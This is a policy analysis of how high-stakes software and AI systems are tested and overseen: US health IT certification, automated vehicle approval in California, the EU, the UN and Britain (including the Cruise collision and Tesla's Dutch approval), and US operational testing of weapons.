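Hospital software has its own testing law, Section 4002 of the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, which set conditions for developers that want federal certification of their electronic health record software. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) runs the certification programme. Certification is voluntary, but hospitals need certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes, so large developers effectively need certification.

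The testing condition reproduced in ONC's *Conditions & Maintenance of Certification* requires developers to test the software's real use "in the type of setting in which such technology would be marketed". According to ONC's *Real World Testing*, the purpose is to show that the software works in practice and not only in an authorised testing laboratory. Few laws on AI or software require field testing so directly, and even fewer require it every year.

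Under 45 CFR 170.405, the regulation that carries out this part of the Act, the yearly cycle has worked as follows:

1. The developer writes a plan that names the care settings, the methods, the expected outcomes and at least one measure for each function it has to test.
2. It sends the plan to the body that certified its software, which checks that it is complete. The plan then goes online.
3. During the following year, the developer carries out the tests with customers who use the software.
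4. If it finds that the software no longer meets a certification requirement, it must tell the certification body within thirty days.
5. It submits a report of the results early in the next year, which also becomes public.

The developer therefore chooses the measures, the customers and the wording of the results. Publication lets outsiders criticise the testing, an opportunity that Washington's face recognition law does not guarantee, but the regulation does not provide for an independent tester.

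The tests are also narrow in scope. The Act requires testing of **interoperability**, the ability of different systems to exchange and use health data. A developer might report that a clinic's software sent 50,000 patient summaries in three months and that other systems accepted 99% of them. This is useful because a summary that fails to arrive can harm a patient, but it does not show whether the medicines listed in a summary were the right ones or whether a doctor could find them there.

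### How far the duty reached predictive tools

Hospitals use predictive software, for example to warn of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, or to estimate which patients will soon be readmitted. Some of these tools count as medical devices and need FDA authorisation. Others fall outside the agency's authority, for example because they support a clinician who can review the reasons for each recommendation.

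From January 2025, the certification programme covered predictive tools that developers supplied with their record software. Drummond Group's *HTI-1 Final Rule* lists real world testing among the developers' obligations, but the underlying requirement still concerned interoperability. A developer could plausibly comply by showing that a sepsis alert appeared on the right screen and that users could send feedback about it, without finding out how many of the patients who set off the alert had sepsis.

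The disclosure rules were more useful. A developer had to provide 31 "source attributes" for each tool, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). These included the tool's developer and funder, intended patients, known risks, training data and performance. Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) adds that developers had to describe any external validation, meaning tests on data from outside the group used to build the tool. A hospital for adults could see, for example, whether a developer had validated an alert only on children.

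### The cut of October 2026

In December 2025 the government proposed to end most of these requirements. Drummond Group's *How the HTI-5 Proposed Rule Affects ONC Certification* explains that developers would no longer submit testing plans and would report results only for application programming interfaces. According to its *Certification Companion Guide*, ONC had already announced in June 2025 that it would use discretion in enforcing the testing rules.

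The final rule, HTI-5, appeared in October 2026. It removed 14 of the programme's 60 certification criteria, instead of the proposed 34, but seems to have kept the proposed changes to testing. *HHS Cut 14 Health IT Rules, Not 34* (Gayed, 2026), an investment newsletter, reports that the rule ends the yearly plans and requires developers to report results only for the main data interfaces and those through which doctors request an insurer's approval in advance. Most of the rule takes effect on 28 December 2026, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a review by GAO, the congressional audit office.

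The rule also ends the 31 disclosures for predictive tools and the duty to manage their risks. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, notes that certification audits will no longer cover how developers monitor "model drift", the gradual loss of accuracy as patients or practices change. According to Gayed, ONC said that busy clinicians hardly used the disclosures and that the benefits had not justified the cost.

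Clinicians are unlikely to read a table of training data during an emergency, but the hospital committee that decides whether to buy the tool has more time and more use for it. The cut to testing matters less for predictive tools because the tests did not have to measure their accuracy. Congress's condition remains in the Act, so a later administration could ask for fuller reports without a new law.

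### How a hospital can test a predictive tool itself

Without these disclosures, a hospital that wants to know whether a sepsis alert works on its own patients has to ask for evidence in its contract with the vendor or test the alert itself. A silent test, in which staff do not see the alerts, carries little risk.

Suppose that an imaginary hospital does this for three months and 8,000 admissions, and the tool raises an alert for 800 patients. Specialists read all 800 records and find sepsis in 240, a positive predictive value of 30%. They cannot read the other 7,200 records, so they take a random tenth of them and find 12 patients with sepsis whom the tool had missed. That suggests about 120 missed patients in all:

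sensitivity ≈ 240 ÷ (240 + 120) ≈ 67%

The estimate is rough because it depends on those 12 patients. Allowing for chance, the true sensitivity could be between about 53% and 79%. Reading more of the records that had no alert would narrow this range far more than rereading the flagged ones.

The specialists should not see the tool's output while making their diagnoses, since it might sway them. They should also note when treatment began, because an alert that arrives after the doctor has ordered antibiotics is correct but useless. If 100 of the 240 correct alerts came too late, the tool gave useful warning for only 140 of about 360 patients, or 39%.

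A silent test does not show how staff will respond. At these rates, seven in ten alerts would be false, and nurses might soon ignore them. If the hospital goes ahead, it should introduce the alert on a few wards first, record how often staff act on it, and compare how quickly patients get treatment on those wards and on wards that do not yet have it.

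## Automated vehicles

The rules for automated vehicles differ mainly in who runs the tests and who judges the results. In California the manufacturer does both and certifies to the state that its vehicles are safe. Under EU and UN rules, a public authority, or a laboratory acting for it, audits the manufacturer and runs its own tests. Britain has put a "self-driving test" into an Act of Parliament but has not yet authorised any vehicle under it. In all three systems the manufacturer supplies most of the evidence, as it does for medical devices.

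| | California | EU and UN type approval | Britain's 2024 Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who declares the operational design domain | The manufacturer, in its permit application | The manufacturer, in documents that the authority checks | The manufacturer applies; the authorisation names the places and circumstances |
| Who picks the test routes | The manufacturer | The authority or its laboratory, for its own tests | Not settled in the Act |
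| What the manufacturer must show | That it has tested the vehicles and is satisfied they are safe | That the system poses no unreasonable risk | That the vehicle can drive safely and legally with nobody monitoring it |
| After approval | Reports to the state, which can suspend the permit | Monitoring and reports by the manufacturer; the authority can withdraw approval | Yearly assessment of fleets, with fines and suspension |

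### California's permits

Section 38750 of California's Vehicle Code, which dates from 2012, leaves most of the details to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). The DMV issues one permit for testing with a safety driver, another for testing without one, and a third for deployment, which means use by the public. A company that wants to charge passengers also needs permission from the state's Public Utilities Commission.

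Before testing without a driver, the manufacturer must certify that it has tested the vehicles under controlled conditions that simulate their operational design domain as closely as practicable. Before deployment, it must certify that it has completed its tests and is satisfied that the vehicles are safe for public roads. DMV staff review the application and can ask for more information, but they do not choose the routes or conduct a driving test, although the department requires one for new human drivers.

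The DMV rewrote these rules on 28 April 2026. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) calls the changes the most significant since the department first permitted driverless testing in 2018. They allow automated trucks on public roads, and according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), they tighten the requirements on permits, reporting and safety cases for every manufacturer. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

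CCJ's *California sets rules for driverless trucking* reports that the new rules also require a manufacturer to log 50,000 test miles with light vehicles, or 500,000 with heavy trucks, before it can move to the next phase. For trucks, this adds up to a million miles before deployment, half of them without a driver. Up to 400,000 miles can come from outside California if the operational design domain there was comparable and the company has equivalent safety data. Miles from a desert motorway in Arizona could therefore count towards a permit for a desert motorway in California, but presumably not towards one for mountain roads in fog.

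The 50,000-mile minimum for cars is weak evidence of safety, because a human driver with the average US rate of police-reported crashes would complete that distance without a crash about nine times in ten. The million miles for trucks are better evidence, since an average driver would have about two crashes over that distance. But a manufacturer can choose easy miles within its declared domain, and the total distance does not show whether it did.

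The California DMV can restrict or suspend a permit after approving it. Under the revised rules described in its *Final Statement of Reasons*, a manufacturer must direct its vehicles to leave or avoid an area for as long as an emergency official specifies.

### What disengagement reports are worth

California's best-known data on automated vehicles come from disengagement reports. A disengagement occurs when the automated system detects a failure and hands over control, or when the safety driver must take over to keep the vehicle operating safely. Companies with testing permits have had to report their disengagements and miles driven every year. Journalists and investors used the ratio of the two to rank the companies.

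The ranking is unreliable because each company judges which events count. If a safety driver brakes because a cyclist looks unsteady, the company can replay the scene in simulation, decide that the car would have coped, and leave the event out. Another company might report the same event. Companies also choose which roads they test on, so one disengagement per 20,000 miles in a quiet suburb may reflect worse driving than one per 5,000 miles in central San Francisco.

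In 2022, Cruise, the robotaxi company owned by General Motors, reported nine disengagements in about 863,000 miles with a safety driver, or one per 96,000 miles. Waymo reported roughly one per 17,000 miles. Even with only nine events, chance alone would not explain the difference, because the 95% confidence interval for Cruise runs from about 50,000 to 210,000 miles per disengagement. Either Cruise's vehicles drove much better than Waymo's, or the companies differed in how they counted disengagements and where they drove. In October 2023 the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on safety grounds, while Waymo kept operating.

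Ranking companies by disengagements could also make testing more dangerous, because it rewards a company whose safety drivers hesitate to take over. The reports become less informative as a company moves toward driverless deployment. Few events count as disengagements when no driver is on board, and the reports exclude miles driven under a deployment permit.

The reports can still help a company track its own progress if it applies the same definition on the same roads every year, and the descriptions of individual events can reveal recurring faults. The 2026 rules appear to put more weight on system failures. CCJ lists crash reports and system failures, not disengagements, as examples of the safety data a company needs for miles driven elsewhere. A failed sensor is easier to verify than a safety driver's judgement, although the failure that did the most damage to Cruise involved software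 that misidentified what had happened.

### The Cruise collision

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact and started to pull the car over with the woman still underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour. She survived with serious injuries.

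Cruise met officials the next day. More than a hundred of its employees already knew about the dragging, according to a January 2024 report by Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise hired to investigate its conduct. Its representatives planned to play a video without explaining it, and did not mention that the car had moved again after stopping. According to the DMV's suspension order, DMV staff saw footage only up to the first stop and learned about the dragging from another government agency. Cruise maintained that it had played the whole video. Quinn Emanuel found that a poor internet connection had probably kept officials from seeing all of it clearly.

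Whichever version is right, Cruise also omitted the dragging from its early written reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator. It told journalists, accurately, that the car braked hard after another driver had caused the crash, but it did not mention the dragging.

The DMV obtained the full video on 13 October. On 24 October it immediately suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing, saying that the vehicles were not safe for public operation and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise could still test with safety drivers, but it soon stopped running its driverless cars nationwide and recalled 950 vehicles to change their software.

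The penalties came later and were small for a company of Cruise's size. Cruise paid $112,500 to the Public Utilities Commission and $1.5 million to NHTSA. In November 2024 it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report, and agreed to a $500,000 fine. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business the following month. Cruise's law firm, Quinn Emanuel, had blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude to regulators rather than a deliberate plan to deceive them. The firm's criticism of its own client is fairly credible, but its conclusion about intent deserves more caution, especially after the admission.

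The DMV acted quickly once it had the full video, suspending the permit eleven days later. The weakness was that, for the first eleven days after the crash, the department depended on Cruise to volunteer the most important fact about it, and Cruise's cars continued to carry passengers.

California could have reduced this dependence by requiring the raw recordings. State law requires a deployed vehicle to store sensor data from at least thirty seconds before a collision, but the dragging happened afterwards. A better rule would cover the minutes before and after a crash and require the manufacturer to send the regulator the complete file within a day, with a signed account of every movement the vehicle made. A company could still deceive the regulator, but it would have to falsify a record rather than keep quiet in a meeting.

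The case also shows a gap in the testing. A track test with a dummy under the car could have revealed the fault, but testers would first have had to think of another vehicle throwing a pedestrian there.

### Bills in the US Congress

Manufacturers certify that their automated vehicles meet federal safety standards and do not need federal approval before selling them. NHTSA investigates problems afterwards. Congress has debated rules specific to automated driving for years.

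Representative Bob Latta introduced the leading bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026), on 5 February. A subcommittee forwarded it five days later by 12 votes to 11, according to The Lobby News' *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026), which lists no later action. The draft provides for safety cases, but Smart Cities Dive reported that Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety, an advocacy group, objected that manufacturers would not have to submit them routinely to the regulator, NHTSA. If so, NHTSA might see a safety case only after something had gone wrong, leaving it as dependent on the manufacturer as California was in the Cruise case.

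Federal rules may come sooner for automated trucks. By June 2026, a separate transport bill, BUILD America 250, included provisions on automated commercial vehicles similar to parts of the SELF DRIVE Act, according to Holland & Knight (2026). The committee responsible for vehicle design had advanced other safety legislation without major provisions on automated driving. Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026) describes the path to a comprehensive federal law as uncertain. Until one passes, states such as California decide who may operate automated vehicles on their roads.

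### Type approval in the EU and under the UN rules

In the European Union, a manufacturer needs approval before it sells a type of vehicle. Regulation 2022/1426 covers fully automated ones, such as a driverless shuttle in a defined area or a car that parks itself. The manufacturer applies to the approval authority of one member state, which can delegate much of the work to a technical service, an outside laboratory that it has designated. The assessment has five main parts:

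1. The manufacturer describes the system and its operational design domain.
2. The authority or technical service audits the company's safety management, including how it finds and fixes dangerous faults.
3. It reviews the safety analysis and checks whether the manufacturer's simulations are credible.
4. It selects scenarios that suit the operational design domain and tests the vehicle on a track and on public roads.
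5. After approval, the manufacturer monitors its vehicles and reports serious incidents and overall performance to the authority.

The system must be free of unreasonable risk. The regulation gives one death per ten million hours of operation as an indication of what this means. By the rule of three, demonstrating this rate would take about thirty million hours of driving without a death, so the authority's own road test can reveal bad driving but cannot confirm that the system meets the target.

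According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, EU approval of these vehicles corresponds to small-series approval, which limits how many vehicles of one type a manufacturer can put on the market each year. The limit for cars is 1,500. A small fleet exposes fewer people to an undiscovered fault, but it takes longer to gather evidence.

The UN's vehicle standards forum adopted similar rules for a wider market on 24 June 2026. They are the first global regulations for fully automated driving (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026) and cover cars, buses, trucks and some lighter vehicles (GlobalAutoRegs). The manufacturer must have a safety management system and present a safety case (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026).

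The forum produced two texts because countries have different ways of allowing vehicles onto the market. Draft UN Regulation 185 is for countries that use type approval and recognise one another's approvals. A parallel "global technical regulation" also suits countries where manufacturers certify their own vehicles, such as the United States. Neither text has yet changed what manufacturers must do. The United Nations (2026) received the draft of Regulation 185 on 28 July and gave countries six months from its notice to object, so it cannot take effect before early 2027.

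### Why regulators combine four kinds of evidence

GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a new UN Global Technical Regulation* (2026) summarises the UN method as virtual, track and real-world testing, and monitoring after deployment. Each of these makes up for a weakness in another.

| Method | What it does well | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Tries huge numbers of dangerous situations without risk | Errors in the model, such as how a wet road reflects headlights |
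| Track test | Puts the real vehicle through the same danger repeatedly | Situations the testers did not think of |
| Road test | Exposes the vehicle to real traffic and unexpected behaviour | Rare events, and conditions absent from the chosen routes and season |
| In-service monitoring | Covers enough distance to reveal rare faults | Anything the manufacturer fails to notice or report; it also comes too late for the first victims |

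The methods are most useful when testers compare their results. Suppose a manufacturer simulates 100,000 encounters with a cyclist at dusk, and the car brakes in time in all but 40. The testers can stage some of those 40 encounters on a track with a dummy cyclist, along with a few of the successful ones. If the real car consistently brakes half a second later than the simulated one, the simulation's other results are suspect too. A road test can check whether real cyclists behave as the model assumes. Once the fleet is in service, testers can turn every near miss with a cyclist into a new scenario for testing the next version.

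Even together, these tests can miss problems that arise only when many vehicles operate at once. At a congressional hearing covered by Smart Cities Dive, Representative Lori Trahan mentioned a blackout in San Francisco that put out the traffic signals. Some Waymo vehicles stopped and blocked traffic. A car that behaves cautiously at a dark junction might pass a road test, even though a dozen such cars can delay a fire engine. A regulator could require the manufacturer to simulate a whole fleet in a power cut and show that its remote staff could handle all the requests for help at once.

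### How the Dutch authority tested Tesla's system

The most closely documented recent example of European road testing involves a Tesla driver assistance system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which the company renamed Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe in late 2026. The system steers, brakes and changes lanes on ordinary streets and motorways, but the driver remains responsible, must watch the road and must be able to take the wheel at once. The rules for fully automated vehicles therefore do not apply.

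The driver's role also makes the system harder to test. The main danger is that ordinary owners stop paying attention because the car usually drives well. A test with professional drivers can measure how well the software drives, but it gives little evidence of how often an owner will look at a phone.

Tesla approached the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, about FSD Supervised in late 2024. RDW granted type approval on 10 April 2026, after about eighteen months of tests and analysis. RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* describes more than 1,000 test runs and over 3,000 hours of testing, on tracks and public roads, in busy cities and extreme weather. RDW also used data from 1.8 million kilometres driven with the system in Europe.

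Nearly all of that distance must have come from Tesla's vehicles. In 3,000 hours at an average of 60 km/h, RDW's testers would have covered only 180,000 of the 1.8 million kilometres. RDW states that it validated how Tesla collected the data and that its own experts reviewed the company's statistics. This is a much stronger check than California's, but on crash rates, where distance matters most, RDW was still examining the manufacturer's evidence.

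RDW compared the test vehicles with recent Teslas that did not have the system. It has not published the measures, the results or the pass mark. Its general manager, Bernd van Nieuwenhoven, told Reuters, "Trust us on this, we tested it extensively" (*Tesla faces EU skepticism over automated-driving tech, records show*, 2026). In its April announcement, RDW called the system safer than other driver assistance systems. By June it said only that the system was "at least as safe". The weaker claim may be more careful, because the law requires a manufacturer in this position to show at least an equivalent level of safety.

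Some of Tesla's evidence was poor. In *Tesla Is Browbeating The EU to OK Its Full Self-Driving Tech* (2026), an investigation in Claims Journal, seven traffic-safety researchers reviewed studies Tesla had sent to European regulators. In one study, Tesla compared cars operated by its professional drivers with cars driven by ordinary owners. The sample was too small to compare crash rates, so the company counted "surrogates" such as honking, indicator use and hard braking. The researchers considered honking and indicator use poor signs of danger, and found no evidence in the study that the system prevents fatal crashes.

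Reuters' *Tesla presented misleading ‘Full Self-Driving’ safety data to European regulators* (2026) reported a different fault in Tesla's American statistics. The company compared crashes in its own cars that were serious enough to trigger an airbag with a national figure that included much milder crashes. RDW replied that it does not rely on marketing claims or external statistics. Norway's road authority, which has seen data from the Dutch assessment, gave this some support by telling Reuters that those data are not the same as the data Tesla publishes (*Pressured by Tesla, European regulators keep 'Full Self-Driving' safety data secret*).

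RDW made Tesla's mandatory reports monthly instead of yearly. According to RDW, by June nearly 40,000 cars had driven about 24 million kilometres with the system in the Netherlands "without any relevant incidents". How much this means depends on which incidents RDW counts as relevant. At average US rates, driving that distance would lead to about 28 police-reported crashes and 0.2 deaths, so having no police-reported crashes would be impressive, but having no fatal ones would show almost nothing.

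### The exemption route

EU rules currently allow hands-free systems of this kind only on motorways, so Tesla needed an exemption. Article 39 of Regulation 2018/858 provides one for new technology that existing rules do not permit. The procedure works as follows:

1. A national authority tests the system and can grant a provisional approval, valid only in its own country.
2. It asks the European Commission to authorise the system throughout the EU.
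3. Other countries can accept the provisional approval for their own roads in the meantime.
4. Representatives of the member states vote. Approval needs at least 15 of the 27 countries, with at least 65% of the EU's population.

Sources disagree about what happens if the vote is lost. RDW stated in November 2025 that the exemption would stay valid in the Netherlands and that other countries could still adopt it. *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026), a Reuters story in Claims Journal, states that a rejection would invalidate the national approvals. Article 39 is more consistent with the Reuters account, since it provides for the approval authority to revoke a provisional approval six months after the Commission refuses authorisation.

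The vote also matters beyond Tesla, because under Article 40 a successful exemption leads to changes in the general rules. In its letter *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems*, the European Transport Safety Council objects that the committee is in effect deciding the future of assisted driving in private. Outsiders have no formal chance to ask questions or submit evidence.

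### Tesla's pressure on the regulators

Tesla pushed for approval in public and in private. At the annual shareholder meeting in November 2025, its chief executive, Elon Musk, urged customers to pressure regulators. On 22 November the company announced on social media that RDW had scheduled a decision for February, and invited owners to thank the authority. RDW asked people to stop because the messages took up its customer service staff's time and would not affect the schedule. It said Tesla was expected to demonstrate compliance by February. The approval came two months after that date.

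Owners also wrote to authorities in other countries. According to Reuters, a Norwegian official complained about the effort needed to answer "misled consumers", and a Tesla manager apologised to him and conceded that such emails do not usually help.

Reuters obtained hundreds of pages of emails between Tesla and European regulators. Claims Journal reports that Tesla repeatedly tried, privately, to make the Dutch examination less intensive, and had some success in setting its terms and methods. *Tesla leaned on Dutch regulator to ease its FSD review, emails show* (Lambert, 2026) reports that the company also balked at a €365,000 bill. In April 2025, Tesla refused to provide more information until RDW clarified how it would keep a particular document secret.

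RDW's replies often emphasised shared objectives. Five experts on automated vehicle regulation who read the exchanges questioned the authority's impartiality. RDW responded that contact with a manufacturer is routine during an assessment and does not compromise its independence.

Discussing test methods with a regulator is normal and often useful, as it was for the IDx-DR eye-screening trial. But the makers of IDx-DR published their methods and results, so outsiders could find the weak points. RDW has cited trade secrets and withheld even how it measured performance, so outsiders cannot tell whether Tesla's requests removed a redundant test or an important one. Publishing the list of scenarios, the pass marks and the number of failures would reveal little about the software.

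### What the other countries did

By the autumn of 2026, other countries had read the Dutch evidence, and some wanted more evidence. Their main objection was that the system RDW had approved let drivers set a speed up to 50% above the limit, or 75 km/h on a street with a limit of 50. Reuters reported that a Swedish investigator was "quite surprised" to learn that the car could speed at all. According to Just Auto, Sweden's road administration recommended a vote against approval unless Tesla dealt with the speeding.

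Regulators were also concerned about local conditions. A Finnish official asked whether the company really meant to allow hands-free driving on icy roads at 80 km/h, and Nordic regulators wondered how the system would react to moose. In Traficom (2026), Finland's transport agency announced that it would assess the system's safety, particularly in Finnish conditions. Such checks are reasonable because a European approval extends a Dutch test to places with very different roads and weather. A Danish regulator was more positive, reporting that the cars had performed very well in Copenhagen's rush hour.

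ETSC's *Lithuania and Estonia authorise Tesla FSD with Belgium and Greece fast-tracking* reported that several smaller countries, starting with Lithuania and Estonia, accepted the Dutch approval without waiting for the vote. A Greek regulator cited data "from the other side of the Atlantic", but RDW warns that the American and European versions of the software are not comparable. ETSC's *Letter to Minister on FSD Supervised* urged governments to wait for real-world evidence from Dutch roads and for public answers from someone other than the manufacturer.

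The larger countries had more influence. France opposed the system in its original form because of speeding and weak driver monitoring, and said in September that it would run its own tests. *Tesla FSD Just Got The Green Light From Germany* (Nedelea) reports that Germany's transport ministry agreed in talks with Tesla to support approval if the car could exceed the speed limit by at most 10%. RDW approved that change on 3 November, according to *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (Afonso, 2026). Tesla also tightened its monitoring of drivers and dropped the name Full Self-Driving.

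On 4 December, France announced that it would vote in favour. The committee votes on 15 December, and French support makes it much easier to reach 65% of the population. In return, the French ministry has asked Tesla for closer monitoring on French roads, according to Claims Journal.

Under the European procedure, regulators who had their own votes and did not depend on Tesla's fees corrected a weakness that the first authority had accepted. They did not need a better test to find it, because anyone could see the speed setting without driving the car. Subtler faults, such as drivers slowly losing concentration, are harder for other countries to find without the Dutch test results or trials of their own.

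### Britain's self-driving test

Under section 1 of Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle passes the self-driving test only if its maker designed it to travel autonomously and it can do so safely and legally. "Autonomously" means that equipment controls the vehicle and nobody is monitoring it with a view to stepping in immediately. Tesla's supervised system would fail by definition, because it relies on a driver to do that monitoring. A vehicle can pass for some places and circumstances and not for others, so the authorisation has to specify where and when it may drive itself, known as its operational design domain.

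The Act requires ministers to publish a statement of safety principles, but does not define "safely" with a number. The principles must be framed with the aim that automated vehicles will be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. This is a higher standard than the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or using a phone. It is also harder to measure, because crash statistics cover drivers as a whole and no register identifies the careful and competent ones. Testers will therefore need a model of how such a driver would act in each situation.

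The UK government published its draft safety principles on 17 June 2026 in *Automated vehicles* (2026). The draft contains ten principles, and the consultation closed on 9 September, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Minister for Roads and Buses* (2026) says that officials will use the principles to authorise vehicles and to evaluate fleets every year, and that the government expects the full framework by late 2027. *Automated transport*, by the road safety charity PACTS, lists the main regulations and the rules on fines among the remaining steps.

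When Allchorne, Folan and McCabe (2026) reviewed the plans in June, no vehicle had been listed as automated, even under Britain's older 2018 law. Practical questions remain open, including who will choose the test routes and how far Britain will rely on tests under the new UN rules.

The Act is more specific about honesty. A company and its responsible managers can each commit a criminal offence by giving the authorities false or misleading safety information, or by withholding information relevant to safety. The penalties are heavier if somebody dies or is seriously injured as a result. Such a law gives executives who show officials a video of a crash a personal reason to disclose anything relevant to safety that the video leaves out.

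## Weapons and military systems

US law on major weapons limits the manufacturer's role in testing more than the rules for face matching, medical devices and automated vehicles do. The armed forces may not put a major weapon into full production until they have tested it in the field under realistic combat conditions, and employees of the company that built it may not help conduct the test. A civilian official, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, approves the test plan and reports the result to Congress. But many AI systems fall outside this rule. In May 2025, the Defense Secretary also cut the civilian staff of the Director's office (DOT&E) by about two thirds.

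### From test plan to production

Section 139 of Title 10, the part of federal law on the armed forces, creates the Director's post and defines an operational test. Section 4171, reproduced in the U.S. Code's *Test and Evaluation*, sets most of the sequence:

1. The Director approves the test plan in writing, including its budget. Nobody may start operational testing before then. The Director also decides how many copies of the weapon the department must buy for the test.
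2. The manufacturer builds a first batch, known as low-rate initial production. This gives the testers weapons from a production line instead of hand-built prototypes.
3. Military users try the weapon in the field. A test agency of the Army, Navy or Air Force normally runs the test, and DOT&E's staff monitor it.
4. The Director analyses the results and gives an opinion on whether the test was adequate and whether it confirms that the weapon is effective and suitable for combat. "Effective" means that troops can carry out their mission with it, and "suitable" covers matters such as reliability and maintenance.
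5. The department decides whether to begin full production, but only after the defence committees in Congress have received the Director's report. The Defense Secretary can attach comments to the report but cannot change it.

The department may legally buy a weapon even if the Director reports that it is unfit for combat, although the members of Congress who control the department's budget will have read the report. The department can also put a weapon into use before the final production decision, but the Director must then report as soon as practicable.

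### Why Congress created a separate Director

Before 1983, each military service largely planned, ran and judged its own operational tests. The National Research Council's *Statistics, Testing, and Defense Acquisition* (1998) describes test agencies that often answered to the organisations developing the weapons, lost staff quickly and lacked the money for adequate tests. Reforms in 1971 required the Pentagon to report test results to Congress and led to separate test commands in each service, but no central office was responsible for all operational testing.

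Programme managers also had a reason to hide bad results. They earn promotion by moving a weapon to the next stage, and bad results can delay or end a programme. According to the National Research Council, Congress recognised this problem in the early 1980s, and it was a primary reason for creating the Director's post.

A letter from the Office of Senator Warren (2026) names two of the weapons whose problems helped prompt the reform, which the Senate approved by 91 votes to 5. The first was the M16 rifle, which jammed when soldiers used it in Vietnam. The Army had switched to a different gunpowder after early trials, and a congressional inquiry in 1967 blamed the change for many of the malfunctions. The second was the Sergeant York, an anti-aircraft gun whose computer ranked approaching aircraft as targets. The Army ordered production in 1982 although trials had already exposed serious faults.

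Congress's auditors found in 1987 that the new office's staff watched too few tests in person and had often copied their assessments word for word from the services' reports. Officials mainly blamed a lack of staff. The National Research Council found that the office had corrected many of these faults by 1998.

The President appoints the Director with the Senate's consent, and must give both houses of Congress the reasons for removing the Director. The Director can take concerns directly to the Defense Secretary without anyone else's approval. These rules protect the Director from pressure by the manufacturer and the service that wants the weapon, but less so from pressure by the Secretary, who controls the office's staff and budget.

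### Keeping the contractor out of the test

Section 4171(d) bars employees of a major system's contractor from being "involved in the conduct" of the required operational test. But if the Secretary plans for the contractor's employees to help operate, maintain or support the system in combat, they can do the same work in the test.

Suppose the Army plans to station two of the contractor's technicians at each base to repair a reconnaissance drone. Two technicians may then repair it during the test, but they may not choose the flights or score the results. If the contractor sent six of its best engineers instead, the drone would spend less time out of action than it would in a war.

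This exception could become much broader for AI systems, because the vendor may plan to keep retraining the software during a conflict. Its engineers would then have a legitimate reason to be at the test, and the testers would have to limit them to the support planned for wartime. For example, if an update normally takes three days to reach the front, engineers should not fix the software between the morning and afternoon runs, because a unit in combat would not get the fix that quickly.

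Section 4171(e) bars the Director from hiring a contractor to advise on the test of a system that the contractor helped to develop, produce or test. The Director can waive this ban by finding in writing that the contractor has taken, or is subject to, enough safeguards to be impartial. The department's Inspector General must review every waiver after the Director grants it and publish an assessment in a twice-yearly report.

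The same subsection bars contractors that worked on a system from helping to set the criteria for collecting data and judging performance, unless their only role was testing for the government. California, by contrast, lets the makers of automated vehicles set such criteria themselves.

The programme being tested still pays for the test. The National Research Council warned that programmes with serious problems may have the smallest test budgets, because their managers spend the money on fixing the weapon. The main safeguard against this is the Director's power to reject an underfunded plan, which depends on having staff who know what a proper test would cost.

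### Which AI systems fall outside the rule

The production rule applies to major defence programmes. *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*, a fact sheet from the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, describes these as programmes above certain cost thresholds and any others that the Secretary or DOT&E designates as major. Many AI systems fall outside the rule because they cost too little or because the department buys them in another way.

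| AI system | Does the production rule apply? | Who can still require an operational test |
|---|---|---|
| A fighter aircraft with AI functions, bought as a major programme | Yes | The Director must approve the plan |
| A drone bought through the "middle tier", a fast route for prototypes and quick purchases | No | The Director, by adding it to the oversight list |
| Target recognition software bought through the software route | Not normally | The Director or the military service, under separate rules |
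| Inexpensive drones below the cost thresholds | No, unless an official designates them | Usually the military service |

The rule also fits software badly. A factory needs months to go from fifty missiles to five thousand, so a ban on full production gives testers time to work. But the department can copy a program to five thousand computers overnight, and may never make a separate decision to start producing it.

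The Director's oversight list can include programmes that are not major, but it covered only 15 of about 110 middle-tier efforts in February 2026, according to the Office of Senator Warren, which cited the auditors at GAO. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) reports that some DOT&E staff said the services could use the middle tier to avoid testing requirements, though this is a concern rather than a documented case of avoidance.

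Congress changed the rules for faster programmes in December 2025. The House Armed Services Committee's *Innovation and Technology Legislative Summary* describes an "alternative test and evaluation pathway" for new military capabilities. War on the Rocks notes that certain software and fast-moving programmes are eligible for the pathway but not guaranteed a place. Congress also told the Director to assess three named efforts in the annual report, including the software that would connect the parts of a missile defence system for the United States. Naming systems individually ensures that they are assessed, but Congress can only name systems it knows about.

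### How the method changes for AI

The US Department of Defense issued Manual 5000.101, on the operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, in December 2024. The aim is still to test systems with real users in realistic conditions, but testers are expected to continue testing as the software changes. Directive 3000.09, updated in 2023, sets additional requirements for autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further action by an operator once switched on.

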